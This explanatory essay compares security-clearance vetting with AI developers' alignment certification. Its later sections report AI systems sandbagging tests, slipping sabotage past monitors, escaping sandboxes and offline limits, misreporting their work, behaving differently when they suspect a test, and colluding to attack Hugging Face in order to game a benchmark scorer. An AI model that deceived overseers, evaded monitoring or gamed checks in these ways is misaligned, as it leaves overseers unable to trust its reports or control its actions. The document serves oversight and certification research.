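| Sign | Guideline today | 1947–1979 (66 people) | 1980–1989 (70 people) | 1990–2007 (37 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts were one cause | F | 36% | 40% | 30% |
| Misuse of drugs | H | 15% | 41% | 3% |
| Alcohol abuse | G | 30% | 24% | 8% |
| Foreign relatives or close friends | B | 50% | 21% | 41% |
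| Allegiance to another country or cause | A | 21% | 21% | 46% |

An agency that had studied the spies of the 1980s would have looked hard for drug users, but only one of the 37 people who began spying after 1990 was known to have misused drugs. Drug use may never have been closely connected with spying, and the earlier spies may have used drugs because many were young, low-ranking soldiers. Or, as Herbig suggests, drug testing may have kept drug users away from secrets. Screening for a warning sign makes it rarer among the remaining spies, so a sign that works well can end up looking irrelevant.

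All these figures describe spies who were caught, and many were caught quickly. In Fischer's data, 26 percent failed to pass any information, and about another 20 percent lasted less than a year. Those who failed at the first attempt were more likely to have abused alcohol or drugs than those who succeeded, so substance abuse may partly be a sign of incompetence at spying. Counterintelligence officers intercepted nearly 40 percent of volunteers before they could pass anything, but only 7 percent of recruits, so spies with professional help are probably under-represented among the spies studied.

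Herbig also found that in 57 of the 173 cases, the spy had been through a personal crisis, such as a divorce, a death or a new relationship, in the months before the espionage. This count has no comparison group either, and Herbig and Wiskoff point out that most people face unexpected ups and downs in any eight-month period.

### Four spies and their vetting

Vetting can fail because investigators miss a fact, because officials see it but misjudge it, or because the fact appears too late. The cases of four spies illustrate these failures, each of which calls for a different remedy.

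**Ana Montes** was an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency who spied for Cuba for at least 16 years. Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1984, while she was in graduate school, and suggested that she look for a job with better access. Colleagues considered her a model employee but noticed her scorn for American policy toward Cuba. Several times, people told security officials that they had doubts about her attitude. The officials looked into these doubts and decided in her favor.

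Her loyalty would now fall under Guideline A, and any tie to Cuba under Guidelines B and C. But disliking a policy isn't a disqualifying condition under any of them, and it shouldn't be, since many loyal officials disagree with the government they work for. Her contact with Cuban intelligence would have disqualified her, but she concealed it. Given the evidence they apparently had, the security officials may have applied the rules correctly. The FBI arrested her in September 2001.

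Clyde Conrad, an Army sergeant, began spying in 1975. Three years later, the Army reinvestigated him and reaffirmed his Top Secret clearance. According to Herbig and Wiskoff, investigators failed to question his apparent unexplained wealth or notice that he often worked late, alone, in the vault where his unit kept classified documents. Guideline F lists unexplained wealth as a disqualifying condition, so it described the right warning sign, but the investigators failed to pursue it. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations during seven years of selling documents, although he lived lavishly and told conflicting stories about where the money came from.

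Such lapses also occurred outside the spy cases. GAO's 1999 audit reviewed 530 investigations for Top Secret access and found that 92 percent lacked required information in at least one of nine areas. In 16 percent, investigators found a possible problem, such as a criminal record or financial trouble, but did not follow it up. The Defense Department granted the clearances anyway. When files are this poor, the fact that a spy was cleared may be weak evidence of flaws in the guidelines themselves.

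**David Boone** is harder to classify. Boone, an Army code analyst, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1988 and offered to spy. Investigators noted his debts during his 1990 reinvestigation, and the Army revoked his access. He resigned the next year. The Army responded to his debts as today's Guideline F intends, but he had already been selling secrets for two years, and nobody suspected him of espionage until 1998. A validity study could reasonably count his case as a success, because vetting ended his access, or as a failure, because it did so too late and never revealed his spying.

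These spies were chosen because they got past vetting, so their cases can't show how often it works. They do suggest that vetting is poorly suited to finding someone who is already spying. Other methods have done better at that. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent, came under suspicion when his first Soviet contact became an FBI source. Michael Allen, a Navy clerk in the Philippines, was caught after co-workers reported his constant photocopying and free spending.

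### In defense of the process

Defenders of the clearance system can argue that its main benefits are invisible. Someone with a history of fraud may never apply, and a clearance holder tempted to sell a document may decide the risk of discovery is too great. Wilder makes a related point about prevention in general: an organization can hardly count the potential spies it noticed and helped before they did harm.

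In *The Insider Espionage Threat*, Heuer gives deterrence a central role. He believes that most people with access have the opportunity to betray secrets and that many have a motive, but that moral values, loyalty and fear of being caught hold them back. If values and loyalty are the main restraints, betrayal would be rare even with a mediocre vetting process, and its rarity would be weak evidence that the process is good.

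Fear of losing a clearance can also lead someone to spy. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at Northrop, fell into debt when his marriage failed. He was afraid that the government would discover the debts in an upcoming reinvestigation and take away his clearance, and with it his job. He tried to raise money by selling documents on stealth technology to the Soviets, and the FBI intercepted him. The arrest of one spy does not always deter others, either. Wilder reports that the 1994 arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow for nine years, prompted his colleague Harold Nicholson to start spying, in the belief that he could avoid Ames's mistakes.

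The claim that vetting removes obvious risks is more convincing. An agency can see without a theory of espionage that a man who embezzled from his last employer shouldn't handle secrets. Herbig and Wiskoff consider initial vetting necessary, especially for young soldiers with money problems. But they would spend more on checking people who already have access, as continuous vetting now does. Vetting also doesn't remove every obvious risk. Roderick Ramsay had robbed a bank before he joined the Army, where he sold NATO's plans for the defense of Europe through Conrad's spy ring.

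Some defenders say critics expect the wrong thing. Herbig argues that the system exists to provide employees who meet the criteria in the guidelines, not to identify spies. This fairly describes what adjudicators do, but as a defense it is circular. If the aim is to approve people who meet the guidelines, any decision that follows them is a success, even if those people protect secrets no better than others. The government justifies the process by the need to protect secrets, so it can't avoid the question of whether the people it approves protect them better.

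### Outcomes common enough to study

Researchers could learn more by studying events more common than espionage, such as leaving a safe open, mishandling documents or being dismissed for misconduct. If they followed 10,000 clearance holders for five years, and 2 percent committed a security violation each year, they would have about 1,000 violations to analyze. At the conviction rate estimated above, the same group would have less than a 10 percent chance of including one or more convicted spies.

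They could then, for example, compare people whom agencies approved despite debts with similar people who had none. If the first group committed twice as many violations, Guideline F would have some support. If the groups did not differ, agencies would have reason to give debt less weight, at least as a sign of carelessness.

PERSEREC had recognized the need for this kind of research by 1991. In *Continuing Assessment of Cleared Personnel in the Military Services*, Bosshardt, DuBois and Crawford (1991) distinguished three things that the security rules were meant to influence: whether people compromise secrets, whether they are suitable for access, and whether they carry out their security duties. The rules were based on the assumption that these were closely related, but Bosshardt and colleagues wrote that the relationships "remain undefined". They called for research to establish the relationships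 and for using statistical data in adjudication.

It is unclear whether anyone has published a study that tests the thirteen guidelines against later violations. Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) describe how PERSEREC expanded its espionage project to cover all publicly known cases in which someone deliberately removed Defense Department resources without authorization. The expansion adds cases, but the project still has no comparison group of people who did not offend.

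Violations are also an imperfect substitute for betrayal, because a successful spy may be meticulous and never make careless mistakes like leaving a safe open. Montes's colleagues thought her dedicated and industrious, so a study that measured violations could easily have rated her among the safest people in the agency. Evidence that a guideline predicts carelessness may be a good reason to keep it, since carelessness also exposes secrets, but it wouldn't show that the guideline predicts espionage.

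Following only approved people would also leave the selective-labels problem in place. An agency could solve it by approving a random sample of the applicants it meant to refuse, but no official is likely to agree to that for Top Secret work. There are less drastic options, because some people with serious concerns already receive access:

- **People who win their hearings.** The 277 contractor employees whom judges approved in PERSEREC's sample are one such group. If they later committed no more violations than other clearance holders, the officials had probably been too strict.
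- **People with exceptions.** Agencies record waivers and conditions, so researchers could find the people who received them and follow their careers.
- **People with interim clearances.** Some work with secrets for months before an investigation turns up something that leads to a refusal. Their conduct during those months is direct evidence about people the agency would have kept out.

None of these groups is a random sample. Judges presumably approve the applicants with the best explanations, and people who know they are on probation may be unusually careful. Still, agencies now know almost nothing about refused applicants, and they would learn something about them from these comparisons.

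Government statistics mostly measure speed and volume, so they don't show whether clearance decisions predict betrayal. In its December 2025 audit, GAO compared ODNI's oversight with 13 recommended practices for using evidence and concluded that ODNI had not effectively used data to guide that oversight. The measures of investigation quality that GAO found missing in 2018 would show whether investigators had contacted the right employers and followed up the right leads, but not whether the facts in a complete file predict betrayal.

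### What an agency knows about the people it approves

When an agency approves the engineer, it knows that investigators checked certain sources and that an adjudicator found no concern in them serious enough to deny her a clearance. If the investigation was thorough, the agency can be fairly confident that she has no recent felony conviction or large public debt. It knows much less about her loyalty, and even less about what she will do ten years later if her circumstances change, for example after a divorce.

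The government convicts about one or two clearance holders in a million of espionage each year. This rate is the closest thing the system has to a measured risk, but it describes a group and counts only convicted spies. The published evidence doesn't show how much of this low rate is due to vetting. If Heuer is right about values and loyalty, a much more lenient process might produce nearly the same rate. If vetting keeps out or deters most would-be spies, the rate could be several times higher without it.

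The conduct in a typical file is more like carelessness or petty dishonesty than espionage, so vetting probably does more to prevent those than to prevent spying. This will remain a guess until someone follows a large group of approved people and compares their later conduct with what was in their files.

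## What an alignment certificate built this way would look like

The US government decides who gets a security clearance without having shown that its criteria predict betrayal. AI developers now make a similar decision about their own models. Before releasing a model, a developer collects test results, monitoring records and outsiders' findings, then judges whether the model is aligned enough to use. The developer usually explains this judgment in a system card, a long public document about the model and its tests.

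### How Anthropic arrives at "low"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. For the reasoning, Anthropic refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which it published in August, before Opus 5.5 came out. The argument there consists of eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
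2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about should do little harm.
3. The models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts should also do little harm.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if claim 3 is wrong.
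7. Anthropic has considered the right threats.
8. The risk that someone deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

Claims 1, 5 and 6 concern what a misaligned model could get away with. A model with serious hidden flaws could still deserve a low risk rating if it was bad at hiding its actions and Anthropic guarded it well. Like a clearance adjudicator, Anthropic is therefore certifying that the risk is acceptable, not that the model is aligned.

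Anthropic supports claim 3 with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic says each kind alone makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and all four together make it "very unlikely". The combined conclusion holds only if the four are fairly independent. Suppose the initial chance of hidden misalignment is 20 percent, and each kind of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the model is sound. Four independent kinds would reduce the chance to about 0.3 percent. If all four depend on one assumption, for example that severe misalignment would have shown up in tests by now, they count as one piece of evidence, and the chance falls only to about 8 percent.

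The evidence about Opus 5.5 is mostly favorable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on its automated behavioral audit, which puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it was given. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. That result bears more on misuse by people than on the model's own aims.

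Two outside organizations, Frontier Design and METR, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had access for ten business days and used five tasks to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. METR (2026) says it did not assess the model's alignment or check Anthropic's compliance with any threshold. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. METR's involvement therefore does not directly support the "low" rating, which Anthropic assigned itself.

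The rating depends on more than the scores. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 found no new concerning alignment properties compared with Fable 5, an earlier model that Anthropic had rated "very low" risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Opus 5.5 then did better than any earlier model on the main audit and was still rated "low". That is reasonable, because the incidents had cast doubt on how much the tests could reveal.

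The newest case is Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November and also rated "low". This time the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it along with Frontier Design and METR. In more than 1,800 scenarios, Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep it from reaching other systems. Most tasks could be solved only by escaping. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But its outputs also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

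### OpenAI's two decisions about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) has no rating like Anthropic's, but it describes Astra as better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behavior.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. The model has more control over its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI responds that Astra mostly did these things because testers had told it to, and that it breaks safety rules less often than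 Sol overall. OpenAI also monitors for misalignment whenever outside customers use Astra with tools.

If the monitors in the Codex simulation relied partly on chains of thought, these findings weaken the favorable result. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80. If the monitor flagged Astra 40 times, Astra misbehaved 50 times at the same detection rate, but 80 times if the rate fell to 50 percent, which would be only a small improvement over Sol. In contrast to the favorable result, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

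OpenAI decided differently about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and confirmed on 28 September that it would not release it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

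The model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI didn't let this improvement make up for the failures. DOHA judges likewise seldom let strength under one guideline make up for weakness under another.

OpenAI released a model it considered better aligned than the previous one and held back one that was more deceptive than its predecessor. This suggests that the company partly judges each model against the last. This standard prevents decline, but it doesn't show that the last model was good enough. The clearance system avoids this problem because an adjudicator can't approve an applicant merely for being more honest than the last person who held the job.

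### Safety cases and other proposals

Some researchers want AI developers to justify each decision with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, where "safe enough" means that the risk is not unacceptable. SEAD 4 sets a similar standard, "acceptable security risk", and, like a safety case, puts the burden of persuasion on the party seeking approval.

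The paper counts training as part of development, so a developer could have to make a safety case before a training run begins. The developer couldn't yet test the finished model, so it would have to argue from how well it could contain and monitor the model. OpenAI has adopted some of the necessary safeguards. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. OpenAI kept a significant amount of work paused until it met the new security requirements. A safety case would also explain why these safeguards are enough.

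On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to work offline got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A safety case that relied on isolation alone would have failed, and one that relied on monitoring would have needed evidence that two and a half hours was fast enough.

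A safety case differs from SEAD 4 mainly in who chooses the topics. The developer writes the argument for its own system and may leave out an awkward subject. SEAD 4 gives every adjudicator the same thirteen subjects to consider. The two could work together if an outside body published a list of concerns and the developer had to address each one in its safety case.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a related idea to the US Senate, an agency that would license the most capable AI projects and could revoke their licenses. Some users of AI models already go through vetting. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organizations must apply through verification programs to use Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI has used something closer to a clearance for the model itself, requiring Astra to pass an alignment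 evaluation before wider use inside the company, where a model may get access to valuable code and research.

### Comparison with SEAD 4

The table compares the clearance process with what the two developers do now.

| Feature | SEAD 4 and the clearance process | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Thirteen guidelines for all agencies | Its own Responsible Scaling Policy and the eight claims | Its own Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework |
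| Listed mitigating conditions | 64 | Arguments about safeguards, specific to each assessment | Arguments about test conditions and monitoring, specific to each model |
| Rule for doubt | Doubt counts against the applicant | More uncertainty led to a worse rating, but not to a halt in releases | A promise to slow or stop if it can't make a system safe enough |
| Adjudicator separate from sponsor | Yes for contractors; often not for an agency's own staff | No | No |
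| Written reasons | Required for refusals | Public reasons for releases | Public reasons for releases; brief public comments on GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Appeal | Judge, then Appeal Board | Critics can object, but Anthropic decides | Critics can object, but OpenAI decides |
| Conditional approval | Formal exceptions, including conditions and waivers | Fewer safeguards for vetted users only | Restored access with added monitoring |
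| Rechecking | Continuous vetting | Risk Reports, and a new assessment for each model | Monitoring during use, and dated updates to system cards |

Both developers publish criteria, but each writes its own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws partly on legal definitions from California and the European Union. Even so, the two companies' conclusions are hard to compare, because one is a rating of "low risk" and the other is a claim to be "better aligned than Sol".

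The largest difference is that the engineer's employer doesn't decide whether she gets a clearance, while an AI developer builds, tests and judges its own model and earns money from releasing it. The Defense Department's General Counsel stopped DCSA from hearing cases it had investigated, and AI developers have a much stronger interest in the result than DCSA did. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can rule against its own product, but not how often a more independent body would have done so.

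Developers also lack a clear rule for resolving doubt. For example, Anthropic had a threshold for a different risk, the speed of AI research, which would be reached if AI doubled the company's rate of progress. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that METR had just estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times, from a similar internal model. A rule that resolved doubt in favor of safety would treat the threshold as reached, since the speedup could well be above 2. Without such a rule, Anthropic could reasonably decide either way. The day after the release, it disclosed in an investor filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

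In clearance decisions, the government must explain a refusal but says little about an approval. AI developers do almost the reverse. They publish long explanations when they approve a model, but the public learned OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra mainly from short comments to journalists. Reasons for approvals matter more for public safety, because a wrong approval exposes other people to harm. Reasons for refusals would still be useful, since they would show other developers what standard a model has to meet.

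Conditional approval is already common. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment, and restored limited access with closer monitoring. A clearance holder might go through similar steps after an arrest.

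A relevant example for rechecking is OpenAI's (2026) dated list of changes to the Astra system card. In September, OpenAI corrected some health results and added Astra's scores on newer versions of the alignment tests. A week later it added always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent has more chances to do harm than a model that answers one request, so a certificate for Astra should state which uses it covers.

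### A draft guideline on deceiving overseers

The draft guideline below was written for this reference and is not a published standard. It applies SEAD 4's form to one concern, an AI system deceiving the people who oversee it. It would be one of several guidelines, with others covering subjects such as exceeding authorized limits.

**The concern.** Overseers rely partly on a system's own account of its work and on how it behaves in tests. A system that misleads them can hide other problems and make the rest of the evidence less reliable.

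**Conditions that may be disqualifying:**

- (a) The system gave a false account of its actions, or left out important ones, although it had the information to report them correctly.
- (b) It hid its actions from a monitor or reviewer, or tampered with a record of them.
- (c) It deliberately performed below its ability in a test.
- (d) It behaved substantially better when there were signs of a test than when there were none.
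- (e) It gave a false explanation when someone asked about any of the above.

**Conditions that may mitigate the concern:**

- (a) Evaluators told the system to deceive them, and it did not do so in similar tests without that instruction.
- (b) The false account came from an error that the developer can reproduce, such as a tool that returned the wrong result.
- (c) The system corrected its account before anyone challenged it.
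- (d) The developer found the cause and retrained the system, and the behavior did not return in new tests that played no part in the retraining.
- (e) Controls that do not depend on the system's honesty would catch the deception before it did serious harm.

Mitigating condition (c) comes from Guideline E, on personal conduct. Condition (d) requires new tests because a developer can train a system to pass the old ones without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Condition (e) has no close equivalent in SEAD 4 because an agency can't check everything an employee does, while a developer can record far more of what an AI system does.

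The reported problems with GPT-6.1 Astra would fall under disqualifying condition (a). Astra also evaded monitors when testers pushed it to, which would fall under (b). OpenAI's reply is essentially mitigating condition (a).

The certifier would then weigh the system as a whole. Two of the nine whole-person factors apply unchanged, five need changes, and two do not apply.

| SEAD 4 factor | Treatment | Version for an AI system |
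|---|---|---|
| Nature, extent and seriousness | Keep | What did the system hide, and what harm could follow? |
| Circumstances and knowing participation | Change | What information and instructions did it have? |
| Frequency and recency | Change | How often did it happen, in how many trials, and in which version of the model? |
| Age and maturity | Drop | A finished model doesn't grow up, and the version number covers changes in training |
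| Voluntariness | Change | Did it deceive without an instruction to do so? |
| Rehabilitation | Change | Did retraining work in new tests? |
| Motivation | Drop | No accepted method can establish a model's motive, so the certifier records what the deception achieved |
| Pressure, coercion or exploitation | Change | Can users, or hostile text in a file or web page, get it to deceive? |
| Likelihood of recurrence | Keep | How often would it happen in the proposed use? |

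The draft also adds possible damage, a factor that SEAD 4 lacks. The certifier must consider what the system could reach and how many copies would run at once.

### Applying the draft

Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to change its internal software without human review. The agent would do 50,000 tasks a week. The developer submits these findings:

- In 2,000 ordinary tasks, the agent claimed 24 times to have run tests that it had not run, a rate of 1.2 percent.
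- After retraining, it made 2 such claims in 1,000 new tasks, or 0.2 percent. Half of the new tasks contained obvious signs of a test, and both false claims came from the other half.
- In 500 tasks, evaluators told it to hide a harmful change. The monitor missed 40 of the changes, or 8 percent.
- In 500 similar tasks without that instruction, evaluators found no hidden or harmful changes.
- A separate program that compares the agent's claims with the computer's own logs catches 99 percent of false claims about tests.

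The false claims meet disqualifying condition (a). Retraining reduced but did not eliminate them, so mitigating condition (d) applies only in part. At a rate of 0.2 percent, the agent would make about 100 false claims a week. The log check would catch all but about one of these, so mitigating condition (e) largely resolves the concern.

The hidden changes meet disqualifying condition (b). Mitigating condition (a) applies, because the agent hid changes only when evaluators told it to. But 500 clean tasks don't prove that it would never hide changes without being told to. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, the agent would make 300 harmful changes a week, and the monitor would miss about 24 of them if it missed 8 percent, as it did in the tests.

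The evidence on disqualifying condition (d) is unclear. If signs of a test made no difference, there would still be a one in four chance that both false claims came from the half of the trials without such signs. The finding therefore doesn't establish that the agent behaves better in tests, but it leaves a doubt, which the developer could have reduced by running more trials. The developer also submitted nothing about hostile text, so the certifier can't judge the factor on pressure and exploitation.

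On the other factors, the false claims were moderately serious, the agent made them without being told to, and two of them occurred in the version up for approval. The possible damage is large because the agent could alter software that the developer uses to build and monitor other models. Since doubt counts against the applicant, the certifier should refuse the agent permission to make unreviewed changes.

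A conditional approval would still be reasonable. The agent could propose changes if a person reviewed each one before it took effect, the log check ran on every task, and the agent had no access to monitoring systems or to files from outside the company. The approval would end when the developer retrained the model, and the certifier would suspend it if anyone found that the agent had tried to hide something without being instructed to.

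Human review would limit the agent to the number of changes that staff can read, so the developer would lose much of the benefit of using it. The developer would also know what evidence could change the decision. About 30,000 tasks without a harmful change would lower the upper limit on the rate of harmful changes from 0.6 percent to 0.01 percent, or at most 5 a week. The certifier would still have to decide whether that rate was acceptable.

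Another certifier could read the same file and approve the agent outright, perhaps because she gave more weight to the 500 clean tasks. The draft allows this. Experienced adjudicators disagreed about difficult cases in the 1999 workshop, and AI certifiers have far less experience. Any organization that issued such certificates should have several people decide each file independently, and should publish how often they agree.

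### Why use this design now

The strongest argument for the design is that developers already make these decisions. Anthropic announced new models in July, twice in September and in November. If certifiers waited for a validated measure of alignment, developers would keep releasing models on their own judgment. A common list of concerns would at least require each developer to address the same subjects, including ones where its results were poor.

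Written reasons also let outsiders find weak points. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of the card's conclusions, including a "very low" alignment risk, are more confident than Anthropic's methods justify, though it accepts that the card is thorough and doesn't argue that the model is unsafe. The critic could make this argument because Anthropic had published both its conclusions and the findings that cast doubt on them. If Anthropic had published only the "very low" rating, readers couldn't have checked it.

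The same is true of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic presents its argument as a set of changes from earlier models, so thezvi could list the claims that had weakened, including claim 1, because the model's covert capabilities had grown, and parts of claims 3 and 4. Anthropic considered the remaining support more than sufficient. Thezvi tentatively agreed that the risk was still low, but worried that this method could let Anthropic keep using an old argument after many small changes had undermined it. He also complained that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then relies on an overall impression, and he asked what results would have changed its biology and cybersecurity ratings.

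SEAD 4 would only partly address that complaint, because adjudicators also rely on an overall impression and have no fixed thresholds. The draft guideline does somewhat better, since it lists facts that count against a system and facts that can mitigate them. A certifier could go further by stating before the tests which results would lead it to refuse a certificate, which would make a bad result harder to explain away.

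A formal certificate could also make a weak judgment look authoritative. Customers may read "certified" as "aligned", even if the certifier only found the risk acceptable for one use. The certificate should name the model version, the permitted use, the conditions and the remaining concerns. If the certifier approved the coding agent without stating these limits, a customer might let it change software without review, which the certifier had refused to allow.

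## Which assumptions carry over from people to AI systems

SEAD 4 is designed for evaluating people, and its lists of conditions depend on things that adjudicators can take for granted about them. A certifier who uses the same format for AI systems also makes at least six of these assumptions. Most of them fail at least in part for AI systems, though a certifier can sometimes compensate in ways that an adjudicator can't.

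### Understanding motives

An adjudicator knows why debt might matter because she knows what it is like to need money. This understanding lets her distinguish an engineer who went into debt because of illness from a gambler who owes the same amount, and many of the mitigating conditions rely on it.

Nobody understands AI systems as well as adjudicators understand people. If a coding agent falsely claims to have run tests, it may have misread a log, its training may have rewarded confident reports, or it may be pursuing an aim that its developer didn't intend. The record of the false claim looks the same in all three cases, though each explanation suggests something different about what the agent would do with more access.

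A case from July 2026 shows how unfamiliar an AI system's reasons can be. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI must attack software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Many of the tasks were impossible. Two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

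The agents acknowledged in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because the results might help other agents cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing but would give the others information. An adjudicator trained to look for greed, resentment or divided loyalty would not have predicted this.

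A certifier may be able to study an AI system's training instead of its motives, because the developer can keep records of that training. No agency has a record of everything that shaped an applicant. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had included working with other agents in certain cases, which could explain their behavior, but OpenAI and METR had agreed not to cover that question. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigators to ask whether misbehavior can be traced to specific training runs.

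A certifier also wouldn't need to know a system's motives if she knew how often each warning sign accompanies each kind of harm. Insurers use accident statistics this way, charging young drivers more without knowing why any particular one will crash. Certifiers don't yet have similar data, and until they do, they should give little weight to any excuse that depends on what a system was trying to do.

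### Behavior during tests

Most of the engineer's file describes things she did before she applied. She paid her bills, or failed to, without an adjudicator in mind, so the file is a fairly natural sample of her conduct. An AI system's file comes mostly from tests. If the system recognizes that it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness), its behavior in the tests may not resemble its behavior elsewhere.

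*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, measured how often a model's chain of thought mentioned a possible evaluation. Over one training run, this rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent of test cases. The researchers also found evidence that awareness of being evaluated made covert misbehavior less likely, so the tests could make a model look safer than it was.

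These figures count only suspicion that appears in the text. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of cases when it doesn't recognize a test, and never when it does. If it recognizes 20.6 percent of tests, the measured rate of misbehavior is about 1.6 percent, a small error. If it recognizes 90 percent but seldom mentions it, the measured rate is 0.2 percent, a tenth of the true rate. The certifier can't tell from the text alone which case applies.

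The problem persists in newer models, as Mythos 5.2's outputs frequently include suspicions that it is being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings.

Awareness of a test doesn't always improve behavior, however. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in an evaluation and cheated anyway. They looked for ways to falsify the record of their commands because they assumed a scorer would read it, but the scorer never checked how they had obtained the flag. They showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought, and METR isn't sure why. As long as agents leave their chains of thought undisguised, these are better evidence than commands, but a certifier can't count on this lasting.

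Records of ordinary work are a better remedy because they resemble the engineer's bills more closely than a staged test does. OpenAI's simulation based on internal coding tasks comes closer to such records, and monitoring after release comes closer still. But a new system has no such record, so its first certificate should allow only limited uses.

### A subject that can change overnight

An agency that grants a clearance assumes that the holder will be much the same person next year as when it investigated them. This is roughly true because people usually change slowly, although most known spies turned after they got access. But a developer can change an AI system in an afternoon by retraining it, rewriting its standing instructions or giving it a new tool, and the old test results may then no longer apply.

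An unchanged model can behave very differently when its surroundings change. Early on 11 July, about 20 percent of the agents on a message board they had set up were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. After one agent found a way to read files on the company's server and others learned of it, participation rose above 90 percent. New messages caused this increase, without any retraining.

In another respect, an AI system persists better than a person. Age, drinking and divorce don't change a stored copy of a model, so an investigator could question the exact version that a certifier approved five years earlier, but only if the developer had kept the copy and let her use it. About 95 percent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, short for "highly-persistent internal model". METR couldn't question it because OpenAI had deactivated and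 encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either.

A certificate could address both problems. It could cover one combination of model, instructions and tools, and lapse when the developer changes any of them in a way the certifier has not approved in advance. It could also require the developer to keep a secured copy of the certified version for later investigations. Deciding which changes are too small to matter is hard, because many small changes can add up to a different system.

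### Penalties and honesty

An applicant who lies on her questionnaire risks her clearance, her job and sometimes prosecution. The candor rules work partly because she knows this. An AI system has no career to lose, and the nearest thing to a penalty is training, in which a developer rewards some outputs and discourages others. Training changes what the system tends to do, but not always in the way the developer intended.

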